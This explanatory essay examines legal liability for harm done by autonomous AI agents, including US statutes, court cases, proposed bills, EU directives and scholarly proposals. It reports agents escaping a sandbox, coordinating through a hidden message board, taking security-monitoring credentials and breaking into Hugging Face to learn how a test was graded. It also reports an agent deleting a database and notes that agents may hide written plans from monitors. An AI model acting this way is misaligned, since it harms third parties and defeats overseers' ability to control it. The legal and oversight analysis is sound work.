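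In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so a person had to step in three times instead of 720. The reviewer did not check the other 9,280 actions because they took place inside the sandbox, but a monitor for whole runs has to read those as well.

Some runs are far too long for a person to read. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens to break into a simulated company network. AISI had authorised the attack. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security team was watching for what the agent's actions added up to, so the result doesn't show whether such a team would have caught it. A human team would need software to read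 most of the record, probably another AI model, which can also make mistakes. Making the agent wait for that model's check before every step slows it down, but without the wait, some harm will be done before the team is alerted.

A monitor may also read only what an agent writes down. OpenAI says it needs ways to audit its models beyond reading their chains of thought. If agents learn that written plans lead to interruptions, they may write fewer plans without behaving any better.

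Monitoring reduces privacy even when it works perfectly. The monitor may have to read a customer list to notice that an agent is about to send it away. It will also see what employees asked the agent to do and any private messages the agent opened. The records have to last long enough for someone to connect an action on Monday with one on Thursday, and the longer they last, the more there is for an intruder to steal. In July, OpenAI's agents found credentials for the company's own security monitoring, so the intruder might be one of the monitored agents.

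Watching several agents together is even more intrusive, especially when they belong to different customers. Anthropic could connect the attacks on some 30 organisations in 2025 because it could see activity across many accounts. A law firm or a hospital may have good reason to forbid its AI supplier from keeping or comparing such records. The supplier then could not see a pattern that included both that customer's agents and other customers' agents, and neither could the customer, which can see only its own.

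## Laws on harm done by AI acting without instructions

In California, a company that let its AI agents run unsupervised cannot defend itself in a civil case by saying that they acted on their own. Assembly Bill 316, which the governor signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, abolishes this autonomy defence, which Air Canada came close to using. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell (2025), in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, described her bill as "a simple but powerful guardrail". Its power depends on which arguments defendants can still make.

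### What AB 316 takes away

Under California law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings, so it includes chatbots as well as agents.

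A defendant can still deny that it caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame another person or company. Senators clarified this in a late amendment, according to a staff analysis for the California Legislature. If a car-rental firm sued PocketOS under Californian law, PocketOS could not defend itself by saying that the agent had deleted the database on its own, but it could argue that Railway should have delayed the deletion and ask the court to take Railway's fault into account.

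Under these laws, a company cannot argue that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. A defence lawyer would use much the same evidence for either argument. But a plaintiff can rebut the claim about foresight, for example by producing a warning that the company ignored. If the first argument were allowed, Hugging Face could not rebut it, because OpenAI's agents did attack it without instructions.

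Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls AB 316's ban on that defense "narrow but targeted". It traces the idea behind the ban to IBM, which taught in 1979 that a computer can't be accountable. The article argues that if computers make decisions anyway, accountability passes to whoever built, modified or deployed them. This is the tool view of responsibility, and its usual weakness is that it doesn't specify which of those people should pay. Yao points out that AB 316 leaves that question to the courts.

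American courts might well have rejected the autonomy defence even without the new law. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites a standard summary of US agency law, under which a computer program is an instrument of the person using it. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who abandoned his work to do something of his own, which lawyers call a frolic, but a company couldn't use that defence for a program classed as its instrument. The firm also notes that nearly every state has adopted a model law under which an agent's agreement can bind its user even if no human reviewed it. If such a law had covered the Davos sponsorship, Heyneman might have struggled to disown it.

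AB 316 only affects who bears a loss after the harm. It doesn't require anyone to monitor an agent over a long run or keep records of what it does. Another Californian law, SB 53, comes closer to doing so. Yao describes it as imposing safety frameworks, incident reporting and risk management on developers of the most advanced models. The frameworks must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. But SB 53 is about catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, so a developer could comply without a plan for a break-in on the scale of July's.

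### A negligence claim by a breached company

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, it would have to rely on an existing right to sue, most obviously for negligence, because AB 316 doesn't create a new one. At a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion in October, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said that a plaintiff has to prove a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

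*Duty* is the easiest part to establish, because California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care in managing their property. OpenAI was running its own software on its own machines, so Hugging Face could rely on this rule without needing a theory of what an agent is.

*Breach* would take up most of the trial. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability *P* of an accident multiplied by the loss *L*:

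B < P × L

An example with invented numbers applies this to OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests on 7 July. In the example, a longer delay to investigate would have cost $200,000, and a break-in would do $5 million of damage. OpenAI should then have waited if the chance of a break-in was above 4%, since $200,000 ÷ $5 million = 0.04.

Someone who held the tool view of risk would have put the chance well below that, because staff had fixed the known flaw. At 1%, the expected loss is $50,000 and the restart looks sensible. Someone who expected the agents to look for another way out might have said 20%, which raises the expected loss to $1 million and makes the restart look careless. In court, most of the argument about whether these systems are tools would become an argument about the size of *P*.

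Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, and some OpenAI employees knew about the message board. That weakens the defence OpenAI would offer, that the leaders of its response didn't know about it.

*Causation* has a factual side and a legal side. Hugging Face has a good case on the facts, because the agents that attacked it started work after the restart. The legal question is whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face to learn how a test was marked. Hugging Face would reply that it only has to show that a break-out into other people's systems was foreseeable, and that OpenAI had already seen one break-out into its own systems.

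*Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) observes that leaders of prominent AI companies have recently said even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from doing things their users never authorised. These statements help future plaintiffs, because a company that has made them publicly will find it hard to call such behaviour unforeseeable. They would count for less in a case about the events of July if they were made afterwards, because a court looks at what the company should have known at the time. The company could also use them to argue that no reasonable precaution would have worked, though a court might answer that the reasonable precaution was not to run the agents.

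The claim may fail on *loss*. A company that suffers a break-in mostly pays for investigators, staff time and new credentials. American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, when nobody is hurt and nothing is physically damaged. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income when a huge gas leak drove residents out of the neighbourhood. Hugging Face would have to persuade the court that taking over and altering its servers counted as damage to its property. Even if it succeeded, OpenAI could ask the court to reduce the damages because of the flaws in Hugging Face's software. If the loss was $2 million and the court found Hugging Face 15% at fault, Hugging Face would recover $1.7 million.

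Negligence law puts some pressure on companies to guard against harm that builds up over many steps. A court could decide that reasonable care includes monitoring an AI system's whole run, and other companies would then have reason to install such monitoring. But the decision might come years after the harm, and until then each company has to guess what a court will think reasonable.

### Why a prosecutor has a harder job

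The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the relevant offence as obtaining information by *intentionally* accessing a protected computer without authorisation. The break-in at Hugging Face closely fits the rest of that description, but no person intended it.

The agents wrote plans to break in, which might count as intention in some sense, but nobody can prosecute an AI agent. A company normally commits a crime through an employee who had the guilty state of mind, and there was no such employee here. In 1987, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees of the Bank of New England knew, so the bank could be guilty even though no single employee knew everything. Prosecutors could try the same with the OpenAI staff who noticed the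 message board in May and those who handled the alert in June. But their combined knowledge would show at most that OpenAI knew agents might break into somebody's computer, not that it intended them to.

The CFAA makes it an offence to cause damage recklessly, but only for someone who first broke in intentionally. Dickinson Wright explains that the Act also lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000. Hugging Face could probably show that loss, but it would have the same difficulty proving intent.

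By 13 October, nobody had brought criminal charges over the attack, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). The panel that Keith covered warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful. That seems right, because prison is a severe punishment and the requirement of a guilty mind protects people who made an honest mistake, though it also protects OpenAI, whose mistake was much worse than bad luck.

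A civil suit under California's computer-crime law may show how far this protection goes. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI, arguing that the company can't escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". AB 316 supports the nonprofit on that point. However, the computer-crime law also generally requires knowing conduct, and arguing that the company didn't know is different from blaming the AI. OpenAI is fighting the suit. Dickinson Wright reports that the company points to the technical report it published, its decision to slow development, and a model it held back because it didn't meet safety standards. These are reasons to think better of OpenAI now, but they don't help establish who broke into which systems in July.

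### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals court to consider AI agents under the CFAA ruled on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. The case concerned Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an assistant that can buy things for its user. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon had not agreed to this and sued Perplexity in November 2025.

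Amazon had a precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could shut out a company called Power Ventures even though Facebook's users had willingly given the company their passwords. A district judge found strong evidence for Amazon and granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win. The judges held that when a customer sends the assistant to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Unlike Power Ventures, which connected from its own machines, Comet runs on the user's computer.

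The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as common sense because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. This reasoning is hard to fault for shopping, since a customer who asks the assistant to buy a toaster through her Amazon account knows it will visit Amazon's computers. If any website could make it a federal offence to use a browser it didn't want, Amazon would have a lot of power over how people shop.

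Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) linked the ruling to the summer's hacking incidents under the headline "Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might." The Hugging Face case is different because OpenAI had no customer to whom it could attribute the access. If, under the ruling, the user is the one who accesses a computer, and OpenAI was the user, then OpenAI accessed Hugging Face. But the access must also be intentional, and nobody at OpenAI had an intention comparable to the customer's intention to visit Amazon, which made the shopping case simple.

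The most awkward case would fall between these two. Suppose a customer asks an agent for the cheapest printer ink, and the agent breaks into a wholesaler's database to compare prices. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the developer could truthfully say that it did not access the database, and the customer could truthfully say that she did not intend the break-in, so nobody would have committed the crime. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided only on the facts before it, so a future panel could reach a different result when an agent goes beyond its instructions.

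The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits certain acts but does not require anyone to build a better sandbox or read an agent's records. It also gives people little incentive to do either if they have no reason to fear a prosecution that requires proof of intent.

### When an agent hires people

The law has the opposite difficulty when an agent recruits humans. Suppose an agent with an open-ended goal needs to find out when a warehouse is empty. It pays one person on a gig-work site to photograph the loading bay each evening, a second to call and ask about opening hours, and a third to collect a parcel on Sunday. The parcel turns out to be stolen. Each worker ran an ordinary errand, much as each agent in the customer-list example took an ordinary step.

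Under a long-standing rule of criminal law, a person who arranges a crime and has others carry it out unknowingly is guilty of it. Somebody who sends an unsuspecting messenger to deliver poisoned chocolates, for example, is guilty of the poisoning, and the messenger isn't. The rule is hard to apply when the organiser is an AI, because the AI can't stand trial, the people who carried out the plan didn't know what it was, and the AI's owner may not have known about it either.

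Prosecutors sometimes win convictions against "money mules", who move stolen money through their bank accounts, by showing that they deliberately avoided finding out where it came from. The same argument could work against a gig worker who ignored obvious warning signs, but it would be unjust to convict one who simply collected a parcel, since he would be taking the blame for an AI system he didn't control.

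The warehouse could still sue the agent's owner. Because the owner "used" the AI, AB 316 would bar the defense that the AI acted autonomously. To win, the warehouse would need to show that the owner was careless, for example by giving the agent money without limiting whom it could hire. None of these rules would require the gig-work site to check whether one client's errands add up to a burglary.

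### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Two senators want to fill the gap in the CFAA. On 1 October 2026, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The headline of MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* has it that the agents would be liable. The bill is in fact aimed at two groups of people and companies:

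| Who | When they would be liable |
|---|---|
| Operators, who run an agent | They knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss |
| Developers, who make an agent | They fail to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, although they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |

The US and state attorneys general could also sue to stop an operator or developer from committing hacking offences. Developers would face criminal as well as civil liability. Murphy says the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". Before the announcement, Hawley said his proposal would increase criminal penalties, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The CFAA now allows up to five years in prison for a first offence of breaking into a computer and recklessly causing serious damage.

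MeriTalk's summary words the rule for operators so that the agent must be the reckless one. Recklessness in criminal law usually means being aware of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, and a court would have great difficulty deciding what an agent was aware of. Hawley's own description is clearer, because it says users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which makes recklessness a question about a person. If the text of the bill doesn't say this plainly, defence lawyers will exploit the ambiguity.

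The announced version seems to set a lower mental-state requirement for developers than the op-ed did. Hawley had written of companies that *know* their agents are capable of criminal conduct, but under the announced version, having reason to know is enough. The change may matter less than it seems. Any developer of a good coding agent knows that it can hack, so nearly every case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

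In July, OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. A prosecutor would only have to show that the safeguards were unreasonable, which is much like proving negligence. As the operator, OpenAI would have a better defence if recklessness requires awareness of the risk, because its leaders say they didn't know the agents were communicating. This is hypothetical, because the US constitution forbids punishing people under criminal laws passed after the act.

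RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the proposal to making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers used its car to get away. The conservative site also argues that heavy penalties would slow development while the United States is competing with China. The car comparison suits human-directed misuse, such as the spies' use of Claude in 2025, where it is fair to ask how much of their crime Anthropic should answer for. It fails as an objection to liability for Hugging Face because no human directed the AI to do harm. If a manufacturer's test car left the factory by itself and drove through a shop window, few people would say the manufacturer shouldn't be liable.

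The developer rule, as announced, doesn't distinguish between an agent that hacks on its own and one that hacks because a customer told it to. A company with poor safeguards could be liable in either case. Criminal punishment is easier to defend for a company that ran the agent itself than for one that was deceived by a customer. Developers of open models are the most exposed to liability, since anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards. Keith's panel listed models modified by several parties among the hard cases for existing law, and it isn't clear that the bill would make these cases easier.

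This measure would do more than the other American measures aimed at hacking to encourage precautions against behaviour over many steps, because "reasonable safeguards" could come to include monitoring whole runs. A guardrail that checked each action separately and missed a long campaign might not be enough, but courts would have to decide that case by case. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that agents now work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A jury would therefore have to decide whether using one AI system to monitor another was a reasonable safeguard.

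The bill is not law. Dickinson Wright wrote on 9 November that there was still no federal statute on liability for AI agents. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI, and Hawley's position is at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). RedState doubted that any such proposal would advance in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

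Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A group of senators has also discussed a duty of care that would apply before any harm occurs. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, under the plan discussed, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. An auditor at OpenAI in June might have asked why the agents were writing to each other. Nobody had settled what "reasonable steps" would mean, and part of the package would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

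### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone meant harm. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, therefore didn't need to claim that the agents were following instructions. He could argue that running them with weak containment was an unfair practice, whatever they then did.

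"The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," Rieke told Keith's panel. For many years, the FTC has used its power against companies with poor computer security, and a federal appeals court upheld this use in 2015 in a case involving the hotel chain Wyndham. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, which does not mean that any of them broke the law.

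The power is limited to protecting consumers, and Hugging Face is a business, although the FTC could point to the private data that agents took from it. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can order the company to change how it works. Its data security orders have often lasted 20 years and required regular checks by outside assessors. A similar order could require a developer to review sequences of an agent's actions, keep the records and stop a run after a serious alert.

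The FTC would have to specify those measures. In 2018, another appeals court struck down an order requiring a medical laboratory to have a "reasonable" security programme, because the order didn't make clear what the laboratory had to do. The FTC can require precautions over whole runs, but only from one company at a time and normally after something has gone wrong at that company.

States have similar powers. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer-protection law. Among other things, Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. If Florida won, OpenAI would have to take precautions before any harm occurred, though the request doesn't specify what the guardrails should prevent.

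### Two European directives

The European Union has approached the matter through product law. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. Under the text adopted in 2024, the directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law.

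A manufacturer is liable, even if it was careful, when its product is defective and causes certain kinds of damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A victim can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect once the victim has shown that one is likely.

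None of this would help Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and Hugging Face is a company. The directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for work, or the loss of data used for professional purposes. It covers the destruction or corruption of data, but the agents mostly copied it. The attack also took place in July 2026, before the new rules apply.

Under the directive, a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service, and OpenAI never meant to release the internal research model that most of the agents ran on. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of business. Internal use in the EU could therefore count, but a test inside OpenAI in the United States would not. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, though with more safeguards. The directive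 was written mainly with buyers in mind, but an experimental model can hurt people who have never bought anything from its maker.

The directive would work much better for somebody like a retired man in Lyon who buys an assistant in 2027 to tidy his computer and loses 30 years of family photographs when it deletes them as duplicates. He wouldn't have to show that the maker was careless. Where national law allows it, the maker could try to argue that the science of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, but agents that delete too much have been in the news since 2025. The maker also couldn't escape liability by showing that the fault came from a later update under its control.

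The directive mostly determines who bears the loss after harm has occurred. It gives makers a reason to keep monitoring products they have sold, because they can be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. But it doesn't require anyone to monitor an AI system while it is running.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, covering fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. A victim who proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care could, under certain conditions, have asked the court to presume that the breach caused what the AI did. This would have helped victims in cases involving agents whose maker holds nearly all the records. But the rule concerned proof after the harm and added no duty to monitor AI systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because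 it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

A European company whose systems are broken into by an agent therefore has to rely on national law, which varies widely. German courts, like American ones, are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss. French law is more generous, and makes people liable without fault for damage done by things in their keeping. It isn't settled whether software counts as a "thing". French courts also define keeping as use, direction and control, so a developer whose agents had escaped could argue that it no longer controlled them. The French civil code rules out that defence for animals, making the owner liable even if the animal has strayed or escaped.

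## Proposals that treat AI as an agent while holding people liable

French law holds the owner of an escaped animal liable for the damage it causes, whatever the animal intended. Several legal scholars would treat AI agents similarly. They accept that an agent can choose its own steps but would still hold people or companies liable for the damage it causes.

A hypothetical case makes these proposals easier to compare. A developer is testing how well an agent can hack. The agent escapes its sandbox, finds a stranger's password online and uses it to enter a payroll company's servers. Nobody told it to do this. The break-in costs the payroll company $20 million.

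### Judging people by what was reasonable

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that a company might escape some laws by having a program do the work. Many laws apply only to people who acted with a particular intention, and a program doesn't have intentions in the way that people do. They propose closing this loophole with *objective standards*, which compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking.

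The person or company that used the AI would be liable, on any of three grounds. First, a company could be liable for what its AI agent does, just as an employer is liable for what employees do on its behalf. Second, it could be liable for training or supervising the agent carelessly. Third, it could be liable for hosting a program that a reasonable person would know might cause harm. In all three cases, using an AI agent instead of a human one would not reduce the care owed to others.

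The payroll company would probably choose the second route, because the developer would answer a claim under the first by saying that breaking into a payroll company was no part of the agent's job. Otherwise the first route would be more attractive, since an employer pays even if it was careful. Under the second, the company would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have trained, confined or watched the agent better, and that this would have prevented the break-in. That is close to the negligence claim that Hugging Face could already bring against OpenAI.

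The proposal would make more difference to laws that require a human defendant to have acted knowingly or on purpose, such as the federal hacking law. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the AI behaved reasonably. The developer could then be held liable even though no person intended the break-in.

Ayres and Balkin defend this by looking at why the law requires a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making threats had some understanding of their effect, because otherwise people might be afraid to say lawful things. Ayres and Balkin point out that an AI program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

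But the defendant is the developer, not the program. The threat of liability can scare a developer into dropping a useful test, and its staff can go to prison. This objection is weak when the penalty is damages, since negligence law already makes people pay for honest mistakes. It is stronger when someone could be convicted of hacking because a sandbox was inadequate. The two examples Ayres and Balkin work through, defamation and copyright, are mostly about money.

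### Treating the agent's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the law can treat an agent as having acted intentionally without claiming that it has a mind. They cite a 1954 case in which a man named Zehmer signed a paper selling his farm and later said he had been joking. The court judged his intent by how his words and conduct had looked to the buyer, and enforced the sale. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, although a corporation has no mind of its own.

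Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. On the payroll facts, they might come out like this:

| Factor | What a court would ask | The break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | How far did the system go beyond what people had directed? | A long way, since nobody had mentioned the payroll company |
| Goal persistence | Did it adapt to obstacles and keep going? | Yes, since it got past the sandbox |
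| Inducement of reliance | Did its designers build it to win people's trust? | No, and the payroll company never dealt with it |
| Opacity | Can anyone reconstruct why it acted as it did? | That depends on the developer's records |
| Deployment context | Was the setting risky, or were the users vulnerable? | A hacking test is risky |

Their evidence for persistence includes a 50-trial experiment in which agents faced one problem after another. The agents sometimes gave up, but none drifted to a different goal. Under severe constraints, some switched programming languages or wrote their own encryption code, though their instructions had suggested neither.

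The factors have no weights or passing score, and the same conduct could count as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one. Lawyers at Jones Walker, writing on Mondaq, find the factors useful for organising evidence but warn that they are not yet part of any recognised legal test.

After a court treats the conduct as intentional, it attributes that conduct to people. Gervais and Nay write, "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." The developer would pay, and the payroll company could accuse it of an intentional wrong without proving that any of the developer's employees had planned one.

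It would still need a reason for treating the agent's intention as the developer's. For human employees, the usual reason is that the act was part of their job. Here the first factor works against the payroll company. The further the agent went beyond its instructions, the more intentional its conduct looks, but the more easily the developer can argue that the agent was acting entirely outside its job.

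The proposal helps more with evidence. If a developer controlled the system but can't explain what it did, a court could assume that the explanation would have hurt the developer's case. This would give developers good reason to keep records of whole runs. Gervais and Nay would reserve criminal law mainly for people who knowingly exposed others to serious and unjustifiable danger, so they are less willing than Ayres and Balkin to drop the requirement of a guilty mind.

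### Sorting agents like dogs

At Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph have taken the comparison with dogs further than anyone else. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by how "domesticated" they are. Weinstock gives these examples in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026):

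| | Has a responsible owner | Has no responsible owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: the OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: AI used by an army | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock compares AI agents to animals. The victim of a dog bite can sue the owner, whether the dog is a Pomeranian or a pit bull, but the victim of a wolf bite has nobody to sue. He expects some agents to be like wolves when agents direct other agents through thousands of layers, so that no one can connect the harm to a person. Stray dogs, in his comparison, are agents that somebody started and forgot, and that keep running after their task is over.

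The agent in the payroll case is like a pit bull, because it is dangerous and everyone knows who made it. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* compares OpenAI's agents in the attack on Hugging Face to wolves, because they surprised the people who had built them. But the agents still had an owner, just as a dog that slips its lead does. "Domesticated" implies both that an agent has an owner and that the owner can control it, but only ownership matters for deciding whom to sue.

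The agent's owner later wrote anonymously to the maintainer, saying the agent had acted with little oversight, according to Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. To make owners easier to trace, Weinstock proposes digital "collars", standardised data that identify an agent's owner and permissions. A bank's website could turn away agents without a collar, and a shop could let them browse but not buy. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) also discusses ways to register and identify autonomous agents.

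An identifying collar works when an agent accesses a system openly. The agent in the payroll case logged in with a stranger's password and would have had no reason to show a collar. Records kept by the developer would help the payroll company more.

The dog scheme also doesn't settle what the payroll company must prove. In some American states, a dog's owner pays for any bite. In others, the owner pays for a first bite only if he was careless or knew the dog was dangerous. The second rule would have fit the July attack quite well, because OpenAI's agents had escaped before.

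### Five layers of human choice

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that nobody needs to decide what an agent intended, because people's intentions shape everything it does. Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, published the argument in the journal PNAS in October. He divides those intentions into five layers:

1. Somebody chooses the objective that the system learns to pursue.
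2. A developer trains it, choosing the data and the feedback.
3. A company deploys it, choosing the audience, the standing instructions and the safeguards.
4. A user gives it a task.
5. The people using or running it watch for harm and correct it.

At each layer, a court would ask who made the choice, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility they bear.

Hilbert answers the complaint that nobody can predict an AI system by comparing it to a die. The maker of a fair die sets the odds but doesn't choose each roll. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row, which happens in about 0.08% of attempts, would injure someone. The maker still chose to sell a die that sometimes does this, perhaps without a warning. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, and its developer can be responsible for the rare results it should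 have known about.

In the payroll case, one company made the choices at all five layers, so it would pay for everything except any share that was the payroll company's own fault. The layers are more useful when several companies made the choices, as Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS did in the PocketOS case. But Railway, the cloud provider, doesn't clearly fit any layer, because it neither built nor deployed the agent. A court that followed the layers too closely could overlook a company that deserves much of the blame.

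Hilbert also claims that the chain of human intention is never broken. He quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it was nonsense to deny intending the means you take to your chosen end. But here the agent took the means, not the developer. Matthias, who thought that learning machines could leave nobody responsible, could agree that a person chose the objective and still deny that the person was to blame for the break-in. The answer to Matthias is Hilbert's question about whether the harm was foreseeable, which courts also ask in negligence cases.

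His most useful suggestion for the payroll company is that courts should presume an AI system was defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The developer would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The payroll company wouldn't have to work out what had gone wrong inside someone else's model.

### The tiger's keeper

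A person who keeps a tiger generally has to pay if it mauls a neighbour, no matter how secure the cage was. American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. An activity qualifies if it is uncommon and carries a serious risk even when everyone is careful. Under such a rule, the payroll company would need to prove only that the developer's agent broke in and what the break-in cost.

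Testing an agent's ability to hack, with its safeguards switched off, is a plausible candidate for strict liability as an abnormally dangerous activity. Booking flights with an agent isn't, because so many people do it and the usual harm is modest. The existing rule mainly covers physical harm, so a legislature would probably have to extend it to computer break-ins.

Strict liability can also affect how careful a developer is. Suppose that without extra precautions the test has a 10% chance of causing the $20 million break-in, an expected loss of $2 million. Monitoring whole runs would cost $300,000 and cut the chance to 4%. Moving the test to machines with no outside connection would cost another $500,000 and cut the chance to 1%. Both precautions are worth the money, since monitoring prevents $1.2 million of expected losses and isolation prevents another $600,000.

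Now suppose a court judging negligence would expect the monitoring, which other developers use, but wouldn't think of the isolation. A developer that monitors its agents would then owe nothing after a break-in. The table gives the developer's expected cost in millions of dollars, including precautions and damages, with the cheapest choice in bold.

| | No precautions | Monitoring | Monitoring and isolation |
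|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, developer can pay in full | 2.0 | **0.3** | 0.8 |
| Strict liability, developer can pay in full | 2.0 | 1.1 | **1.0** |
| Negligence, developer has only $4 million | 0.4 | **0.3** | 0.8 |
| Strict liability, developer has only $4 million | **0.4** | 0.46 | 0.84 |

A developer that can pay in full adds the isolation only under strict liability, because it would then have to pay for break-ins that a court would otherwise have excused. Strict liability can also stop a test that isn't worth its risks. A developer that values the test at $900,000 will run it if it costs $300,000 but cancel it if it costs $1 million.

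The result reverses for a developer with only $4 million. A 10% chance of losing $4 million has an expected cost of $400,000, however large the victim's loss, so under strict liability the developer's cheapest choice is to do nothing. A negligence rule gives it a reason to pay for monitoring, because monitoring frees it from liability. Strict liability therefore works best on rich companies and can make poor ones less careful.

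A developer as large as OpenAI could pay for the damage from many break-ins of this size, but it might not be able to pay if its agent shut down a country's hospitals. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested letting courts award extra damages when a small accident reveals that a developer risked causing an uninsurable disaster. The developer would then pay for part of the possible harm in advance, while it still had the money.

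### Insurance on the nuclear model

A legislature could instead require developers to buy insurance before they run dangerous agents. Gervais and Nay list compulsory insurance and shared compensation funds among their options, and Hilbert suggests the pool that covers nuclear power stations as a model. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar, 2025) also draws on nuclear law for its proposals on safety records and accountability in AI development.

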